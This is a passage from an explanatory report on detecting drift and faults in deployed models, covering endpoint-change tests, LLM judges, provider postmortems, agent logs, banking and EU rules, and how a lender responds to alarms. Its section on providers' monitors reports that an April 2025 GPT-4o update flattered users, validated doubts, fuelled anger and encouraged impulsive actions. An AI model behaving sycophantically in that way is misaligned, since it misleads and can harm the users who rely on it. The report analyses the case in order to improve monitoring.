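A fixed set also covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a question set with its own error analysis. When the set detects no drift, the analysis gives the size of the drift it could have missed. Most monitoring lacks this information about statistical power. In the paper's trial, the change affected only some dimensions of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed it. Letting the model write a few hundred tokens of reasoning before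 it answered also hid most of the drift. The lender should therefore run its tests with the same settings it uses for real applications.

### Has the model changed?

A cheaper approach ignores whether the answers are right and asks only whether they come from the same model as before. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted the MMD test to text. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers y and y′ have the same token:

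κ(y, y′) = Σ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. Their test had a median power of 77.4% to detect watermarking of a model's text or quantisation, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. It could also detect that a model had received extra training on computer code, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. They found that 11 gave different answers from the version Meta had published.

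A difference is not necessarily a fault, because the answers also change when a provider fixes a bug. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

Some providers also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which contain more information than the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and average each token's log probability over several requests. If āᵢ is that average for token i and K is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

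S = (1/K) · Σ |āᵢ(now) − āᵢ(before)|

Suppose two tokens had averages of −0.5 and −1.2 and now have −0.6 and −1.0. S is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. Even an unchanged model gives slightly varying values, partly because its server processes requests in batches that vary, so the software again pools and reshuffles the requests to get a p-value. A one-letter prompt is enough because retraining or quantising usually alters nearly all of a model's weights, and the effect shows up on almost any prompt.

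The researchers tried three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. AUROC here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. The costs are for sending each method's prompts hourly at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |
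| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nobody confirmed them. Two of the providers they contacted didn't answer and two declined to give details, although one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method also depends on providers making log probabilities available, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned them.

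Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the software picks the most likely token. A small change in the model then usually leaves the answer the same. But if the top two tokens are equally likely, the answer switches between them at random, and even a tiny change can break the tie. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to small changes falls to zero for ordinary prompts and grows without limit for nearly all prompts that produce a tie.

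The researchers found tied prompts by trial and error on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then sent five such prompts three times each. Three draws between two equally likely tokens agree a quarter of the time, so all five sets would agree once in 1,024 times if the model had not changed. On a benchmark like the earlier one, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year of hourly testing. Gao and colleagues' test, also run at zero temperature, reached 0.88 for $67. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the new method found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider had redirected requests to a different model.

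These tests are so cheap that the lender could run one every hour and run its expensive test set only after an alarm. They can't detect a problem that begins with the applicants, such as a wave of forged bank statements, because they don't use the lender's own traffic.

### Judging the answers

To monitor real traffic, the lender can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It can then check the embeddings for drift with MMD or an old-versus-new classifier, as hospitals do with features of X-rays. But embeddings may reflect the topic more than the decision. "We can approve this loan" and "We cannot approve this loan" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close together. A harmless new letter template, by contrast, would move every embedding.

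Some indirect evidence comes from the American retailer Target. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, compared ways to spot bad product recommendations, using 421 pairs of products labelled by human experts. An embedding of the product descriptions had an AUROC of 0.760, and Target's own embeddings, which also reflect customer behaviour, had 0.794. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reached 0.871 when it graded the pairs using written instructions. Target's embeddings were competitive when the two products were meant to be similar, but did much worse when one had to replace the other (an F1 score of 0.42 against 0.68 for o3). The experiment tested pairs individually and did not measure change over time.

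Target uses o3 to judge product recommendations in its live system. Every four hours, the software samples recommendations, the judge scores them from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or less raises an alert. These checks exposed two defects in over six months. In one, a calculation error spoiled the recommendations for a small set of rarely viewed products, a problem that total clicks or sales could easily have hidden. In the other, a children's board book appeared alongside an adult horror novel. On the same 99 products, a new set of algorithms cut the share of flagged pairs from 41.6% to 9.8%, though both figures came from the same judge.

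The judge's reliability is limited by that of the human opinions it imitates. Two experts agreed on 85% of the pairs, and o3 agreed with each of them about equally often. In an earlier set of 116 alerts, experts considered 98 worth acting on, but only 65 met the strict definition of a bad recommendation.

Errors by the judge also make real changes look smaller. The version in use has a recall of 58.4% and flags 11.7% of good pairs. If π is the true share of bad pairs, then

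alert rate = 0.584 · π + 0.117 · (1 − π)

When the share of bad pairs, π, rises by 10 percentage points, the alert rate rises by only 4.7. Target's check for gradual drift warns when the alert rate over seven days is 10 points above its 30-day level. The share of bad pairs would have to rise by about 21 points to trigger that warning, for example from 18% to 39%. The software also tracks the average score, which may react sooner. Nesen and colleagues chose these limits by judgement and have not yet measured detection delays or false alarms.

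### When the judge drifts

A judge is a language model too, so its provider can change it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), researchers replaced one version of a Mistral model with the next and kept everything else the same. The new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. Instructions that work for one judge can also fail with another. When Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the instructions they had tuned for o3, its AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.528, barely better than chance.

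*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a fixed set of old answers with human grades, called anchors. Suppose the judge's average score for the lender's live answers falls from 7.0 to 6.2. If the judge still gives the anchors the same scores, the live answers have changed. If the anchors' scores also fall by 0.8, the judge has become stricter.

But a judge can become unreliable without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a loss of agreement with human graders, and notes that new kinds of cases can cause it. If self-employed applicants start to send invoices instead of payslips, the judge may misread them while still scoring the anchors perfectly. To detect this, the lender needs people to grade a random sample of current answers. It can combine their grades with the judge's using the prediction-powered method described earlier.

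### What providers' monitors missed

Two companies have published detailed accounts of faults in their own models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company launched the update anyway. Results on its test datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. After two days of monitoring, which included users' feedback, it was clear that something was wrong.

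The trial measured the wrong outcome, as the health-care algorithm did when it predicted cost. The trial relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also just started using to train the model, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on that measure. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the trial results look good.

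Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that serves its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began to send 0.8% of requests for one model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A second fault inserted Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. A third sometimes made the software discard the most likely token.

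Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited how engineers could look at those users' conversations. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests, decided to run them continuously on the live system, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

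A change detector would probably have missed the routing error at first. If it sent 15 requests a day, as in the tied-prompt study, it would have had an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once on a given day at the initial error rate. At the peak rate, the chance would have been 93%, but one or two odd answers among 15 are hard to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's routing also tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none.

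In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more problems, this time in its programming tool. The company had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning, then reversed the change after complaints. A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. A new instruction to keep answers short made the code worse.

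| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback started | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: likeliest token discarded | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September | about 10 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
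| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% correct, the company would need about 1,600 independent answers to detect it with 90% power. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers.

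Both companies learned a lot from users, but these accounts include only faults that somebody eventually noticed. The lender can't rely on its applicants in the same way. A programmer who uses Claude Code all day can tell that it has started losing earlier context, but an applicant sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with.

### Why past events make poor tests

Backtesting a new language model on old cases can be misleading, because the model's training data may include the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines claims that language models can predict events as well as people do, and identifies two kinds of problem. Information from after the forecast date can leak into the test in many ways, and even without leaks, the results may not carry over to real forecasting.

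Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about past events. It has memorized 30 of the outcomes from its training data and gets 60% of the other 70 right. Its measured accuracy is (30 + 42) / 100 = 72%, but its accuracy on new questions will be 60%.

A model that can search the web may also find the answer. Filtering pages by date doesn't fully prevent this, because someone may have edited an old page after the event. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. In 2026, an examiner can settle the question "Will this company go bankrupt before 2030?" only if the company has already gone bankrupt, because a no can't be confirmed until 2030. A test that uses only settled questions of this kind therefore rewards a model that always says yes. The lender would make the same error if it counted defaults before all its loans had reached the same age.

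How much this matters depends on the decision. Few websites report whether a private borrower repaid a loan, but many report the collapse of a large company. The lender can look for leakage in two ways:

- It can compare accuracy before and after the date at which the model's training data end. With 500 questions on each side, a fall from 72% to 60% would be four standard errors. Leakage is the likely reason unless the later questions were harder.
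- It can remove the evidence. If the model gets only a company's name and a date, and still predicts bankruptcy as well as it does with the full accounts, it is probably remembering.

Questions about the future avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers yet, but the lender must again wait for outcomes. With nearly one suspected change per endpoint per year, the provider may well alter the model before a 12-month test ends, so the lender has to watch for unannounced changes.

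The lender can get an answer sooner by testing a model with a stated training cutoff. If the model's training data end in 2023 and it can search only an archive from that year, the lender can test it on loans from 2024. This works only if the stated cutoff is right, and the result applies to an older model than the one the lender wants to use.

The most reliable option is a live trial, in which the new model makes recommendations that nobody acts on while the old process continues. A year later, the lender compares those recommendations with the outcomes of the loans it made.

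After the 2026 faults, Anthropic backtested its automatic code reviewer on the changes that had caused them. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted reasoning, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which changes to check. The company doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged.

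### What an agent's records can show

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a payment system. The lender's agent might open a credit file, check an employer's address, ask the applicant for a missing payslip, and then approve the loan or pass the case to staff. The agent may not produce a score, but every step leaves a record.

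| Record | Stands in for | Possible fault | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their order | inputs and outputs | the agent stops opening the credit file | one tool now does the work of two |
| Type of action | outputs | it passes 5% of cases to staff instead of 15% | this month's cases are simpler |
| Reversals | outcomes | staff cancel more of its approvals | a new rule requires cancellations |
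| Human overrides | outcomes | reviewers reject more of its decisions | a stricter reviewer has joined |

The first two records are available at once, so the lender can apply a drift test or a control chart to them. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system. If g(x) is the type of action the system chooses for request x, the drift between version t and the next is

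D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x))

An operator estimates D by running both versions on the same requests and counting disagreements. Random variation also produces disagreements. An agent that approves a borderline case nine times out of ten will disagree with itself in 18% of pairs of runs, because 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18. The operator should therefore first run the old version twice and compare it with itself. D misses changes within a type of action. If the agent starts to approve $50,000 where it used to approve $5,000, both count as approvals. *RADE* recommends scoring the content separately for this reason.

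The best-documented case of agent records revealing a fault is a user's analysis of Claude Code. During the tool's problems in 2026, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ (2026) reports that she found the agent had moved from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms fit the faults it describes.

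So the records contained a signal that the provider's tests did not show at first. But a single audit can't show how often the same analysis would raise a false alarm on a healthy agent. The number of tool calls also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because calls in the same session resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.1, the average session's 34 calls carry as much information as about 8 independent ones.

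Tracking such a pattern from the start would take little data. Suppose that in 80% of cases the lender's agent normally opens the credit file before it decides, and the rate falls to 70%. In a sample of 200 cases, this drop is 3.5 standard errors, so a weekly check would very probably catch it a year before the defaults arrive.

Reversals and overrides are closer to real outcomes, but they exist only for decisions that someone checked. Suppose staff review 200 of every 1,000 decisions and override 10 of those 200. If they get busier and review only 100, they will override about 5. The agent seems to have improved, although its error rate is the same. Dividing overrides by the number of reviews corrects this, as long as staff choose cases the same way as before. It doesn't help if they have come to trust the agent and approve its work without reading it. The lender can check for that by giving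 a second reviewer a random sample of cases without showing what the agent chose.

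## Who has to run these checks, and what should follow an alarm?

From 2011, American banks managed the risks of their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

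SR 26-2 covers both kinds of check. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened, and backtesting is one form of it. Ongoing monitoring examines whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change, so it can include drift tests. The agencies write that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model if errors stay outside the limits the bank has set. The bank can also apply an overlay, a manual correction to the model's output. The bank chooses its own tests and how often to run them.

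The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still monitor the model and compare its outputs with outcomes.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A bank that never backtests its credit model therefore faces no penalty under the guidance itself, but examiners can still act, and may penalise the bank, if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

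The agencies also define a model narrowly, excluding fixed rules that aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The invented lender's score is a model, but its 10% threshold alone probably isn't, even though a wrong threshold can do as much damage as a wrong score.

### Generative AI at banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that reads loan applications, because these technologies are new and changing quickly. It leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls for them. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to request information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. A separate FDIC request, covered in FedScoop's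 *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, mentions agentic AI but concerns examinations of banks' IT.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that fills part of the gap. The OCC (2026) now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, and the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can make payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

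Under the OCC framework summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may track average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm. For riskier systems, it may also test in advance how it would suspend them and carry on without them. The framework creates no enforceable requirements.

### The EU and medical devices

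The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides legal duties between the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 72 requires the provider to have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

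Dividing the checks between provider and deployer makes sense because a provider can compare many customers but often doesn't see outcomes, while a deployer sees outcomes but may not know that the provider has changed the model. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, but banks can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. Deployers generally have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for a backtest of 12-month defaults.

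These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but such reports are a poor way to find a silent malfunction, because someone first has to suspect the device. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but a request for comment creates no duties. The agency can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, such as retraining, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each change.

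### Who does the monitoring in hospitals?

Many hospital models fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, so their monitoring depends on the hospital. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 people who work with medical AI: ten specialists in clinical informatics, five experts in law or ethics, three clinicians and three computer scientists. Nearly all knew that models can get worse over time, but none described a well-established system for checking them. One chief medical informatics officer said nobody had monitored anything about five years earlier, and that the first improvement was to check each model at least once a year.

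A computer scientist described a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months. The hospital found out only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. This was not an AI failure, but a model that used those results would have received wrong inputs throughout.

The people Owens and colleagues interviewed tended to say that someone else should do the monitoring. A machine-learning researcher thought it wasn't a researcher's job and that IT departments were too busy with old software. Others doubted that doctors could do it. One expert compared relying on doctors to taking a football team off the field and leaving only the goalkeeper. Engineers who learn how a model works often leave for better-paid jobs. Owens and colleagues also argue that hospitals have a reason not to monitor, since they may escape liability for harm they never knew about. The interviews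 are consistent with this explanation but can't establish the hospitals' motives.

The sample was small, and everyone in it did some academic research, so the study can't be used to estimate the share of hospitals without monitoring. Some hospitals do have a monitoring system. Luis and colleagues cite reports from the Mayo Clinic, which runs daily, weekly and annual checks, and from Stanford.

Their own chest X-ray study, FAMOS, tested whether software could do the routine work. They used a monitoring platform to run two commercial AI products on 898 old images at one site and 564 at the other. Results appeared on a dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

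The platform also tracked whether people agreed with the AI. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected its findings on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement did not increase at the first site, where experienced radiographers worked in dedicated sessions. At the second, where junior doctors did the task around their clinical work, the fitted agreement rate rose from about 70% to just over 80%. The doctors may have come to trust the AI too much, or they may have learned when it was right. Luis and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no true diagnoses. No individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limits, but for one reader with 18 X-rays, the standard error of a 70% agreement rate is 11 points, so only a large change would be visible.

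FAMOS was a simulation on old images, and the researchers did not evaluate what a hospital should do after an alarm. A dashboard solves the problem Owens and colleagues describe only if a particular person has to respond to what it shows. One of their interviewees suggested copying the rules for American hospital laboratories, which must each appoint a director responsible for checking their tests. The agencies behind SR 26-2 add that the people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough influence to get it changed.

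### From alarm to cause

Suppose the lender gets 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly applications through a phone app. On 3 March, an update makes the app send monthly income instead of annual income. The approval rate for these applicants drops from 70% to 25%, which lowers the overall rate from 70% to 61%. With about 333 applications a day, the daily approval rate has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A control chart with limits at three standard deviations has about a 70% chance of raising an alarm on the first day.

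The lender should check its data and software first, because these checks take hours and a backtest takes a year. Staff review the record of recent changes, count missing values, compare the median of each input with its usual level, and run a replay test on stored applications. Then they split the data behind the alarm by source, region and software version. Here, the stored applications get the same scores as before, but one day's 67 phone applications have an approval rate eight standard errors below normal, which suggests the fault is in the app.

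| What the lender finds | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Stored applications get different scores | changed software or model | return to the previous version |
| One source's inputs change overnight | faulty data feed | repair the feed and have staff decide those cases |
| Inputs from all sources change gradually | different applicants | check whether the model was tested on such people |
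| Inputs look normal, but early defaults rise | changed relation between inputs and outcomes | lower the threshold, then recalibrate or retrain |

If staff find no cause for the alarm, they can repeat the test on new data. A false alarm at the 5% level has a 5% chance of recurring in an independent batch, while a lasting fault large enough to detect will usually trigger the test again. If a fault could injure a patient in the meantime, the hospital should suspend the system before staff know the cause, provided that working without it is safer.

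Next, the lender has to find the affected cases. If it takes ten days to discover the cause, about 667 people will have applied through the app. The lender would normally have approved 467 of them but approved only 167, so it wrongly refused about 300. To identify them, it needs to have kept each application's inputs, score, source and software version, and it needs the date the fault began. The app's release record gives that date exactly, but a CUSUM only estimates it, so a lender without a release record should begin its search some days before the estimated date. Luis and colleagues, who lost one site's data, recommend keeping data longer or copying it automatically.

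### Comparing with a shadow model

A shadow model scores the same live cases as the deployed model, but nobody acts on its scores. It can be the previous version, a simpler model or a candidate to replace the current one. Because both models score the same cases, a change in the population can't by itself explain why their scores differ.

However, a shadow model that uses the same faulty data may make the same mistake. The previous version of the lender's model would also receive the wrong incomes and would probably refuse the same people. If a shadow model did not use income, its decisions would start to differ from the deployed model's on 3 March, and only for phone applicants.

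When two models disagree, a lender can judge which is right by examining the outcomes of the cases they disagree on. Suppose a new model approves 300 people a month whom the old one would refuse. The new model puts their average default risk at 6%, or 18 defaults, and the old one puts it at 12%, or 36 defaults. If one of the two is right and defaults are independent, the lender can trust the new model when there are fewer than 26 defaults and the old one otherwise, and will be wrong only about 3% of the time. In the full set of 7,000 loans, 18 extra defaults would be easy to miss.

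When the new model refuses people the old one would approve, the lender can't learn whether they would have repaid unless it gives some of them a loan at random. The old model also needs maintenance while it runs as a shadow model. If the lender deletes an input that only the old model uses, that model will stop working when the lender needs it for comparison.

### Fall back, roll back, recalibrate or retrain

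Falling back means deciding cases without the model, for example by having staff read each application. If one employee can decide 20 a day, the lender needs about 17 people to replace the model completely but only three or four to handle the phone applications, so it has good reason to find the affected cases first. When the evidence is uncertain, the lender can respond in stages, as supervisors do with the Basel zones, starting by sending staff only the cases near the threshold.

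Rolling back to the previous version is quick, and it works if the new version caused the fault. It doesn't help with a broken data feed or a recession, which would affect the old version too.

Recalibration keeps the model's ranking and corrects its probabilities. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b · ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the old score and p′ is the corrected score. In the recession example, defaults doubled and everyone's odds of default rose by a factor of 2.09, so a = ln(2.09) = 0.74 and b = 1. A corrected score of 10% corresponds to an old score of 5%, so the lender would now also refuse people it used to rate between 5% and 10%.

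The number b corrects scores that are too extreme. In Kopanitsa's study, the calibration slope of the model for deterioration on the ward fell to 0.71. With b = 0.71 and a = 0, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 83%, and 10% becomes 17%.

Recalibration needs far less data than training a new model because it estimates only two numbers. With about 560 defaults among 7,000 loans, the lender can estimate the factor of 2.09 to within about 9%, if defaults are independent. But those loans were made a year ago, and the economy may have recovered since. Recalibration also can't restore a model's lost ability to rank borrowers by risk. If the scores no longer help predict default, the best correction assigns every borrower the average risk.

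Retraining can restore the ranking because the model relearns how inputs relate to outcomes. It is the right response to lasting concept drift once there are enough new outcomes. One hospital specialist told Owens and colleagues that his or her team usually tries retraining when a measure of drift crosses its threshold, but added that this assumes the inputs are still the same.

### How retraining can preserve a fault

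Software that retrains a model automatically after every alarm doesn't check that assumption. In the phone app example, the lender approved 167 people despite their apparently tiny incomes. Everything else about them must have looked very safe, so suppose only 3 of them default. The training data also contain 200 older loans to people whose incomes really were that low, and 30 (15%) of them defaulted. In the combined data, the default rate for people with very low recorded incomes is 33/367, or 9%. A model that relied on this figure would approve people whose real risk is 15%, and at that risk the lender loses an average of $50 per loan, as in the earlier threshold example.

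The outcome delay makes this fault hard to trace. The March loans enter the training data the following March, perhaps long after someone has repaired the app and forgotten about it. The live inputs will be correct by then, but the model will be faulty. If the software also resets the reference window whenever it retrains, a drift test may compare new data with data from the faulty period. Retraining can also go wrong when the data are accurate, for example if treatment has changed the outcomes.

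The lender should mark affected cases in its archive, then correct them or leave them out of retraining. Before a retrained model takes over, someone should compare it with the old one on recent cases that neither model learned from, with separate results for the groups a fault would hurt most. The lender can then run the new model in shadow mode for a few weeks and keep the old version ready for a rollback. This takes longer than automatic retraining, but the lender can rely on staff or a recalibrated model in the meantime.

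### Correcting past decisions

Repairing the app helps future applicants but not the 300 people the lender has already refused. Legal 500 reports that the OCC suggests that after an error a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the correction is complete. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, but these steps suit any decision system.

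The lender can restore the correct incomes and rescore all 667 applications with the model and threshold it used in March. A newer model might refuse some of these people for unrelated reasons, which would confuse the effect of the error with that of a later policy change. The lender should then contact everyone whose decision changes, rather than wait for complaints.

A new loan offer may come too late to help an applicant who was wrongly refused. If they borrowed $5,000 elsewhere for a year at an interest rate 5 percentage points higher, they paid about $250 extra. The lender that refused them should consider compensating them, and should correct any record of the refusal that could influence later decisions. Harm from a medical error may be irreversible, but a hospital can recall patients whose scans a faulty model classified as normal, and some may still benefit from treatment.

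Errors in people's favour call for a different response. If the fault had led the lender to approve loans it would otherwise have refused, cancelling them would make borrowers suffer for the lender's mistake. The lender can instead accept the losses and offer help to borrowers who struggle to repay.

Someone outside the team that ran the system could verify the work by checking a random 60 of the 300 cases. If all 60 people received a correct new decision, the lender can be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 5% of the group. This check covers only people on the list, so the reviewer should also sample applications from just before 3 March and from other channels, in case the fault started earlier or spread further than the lender believes.
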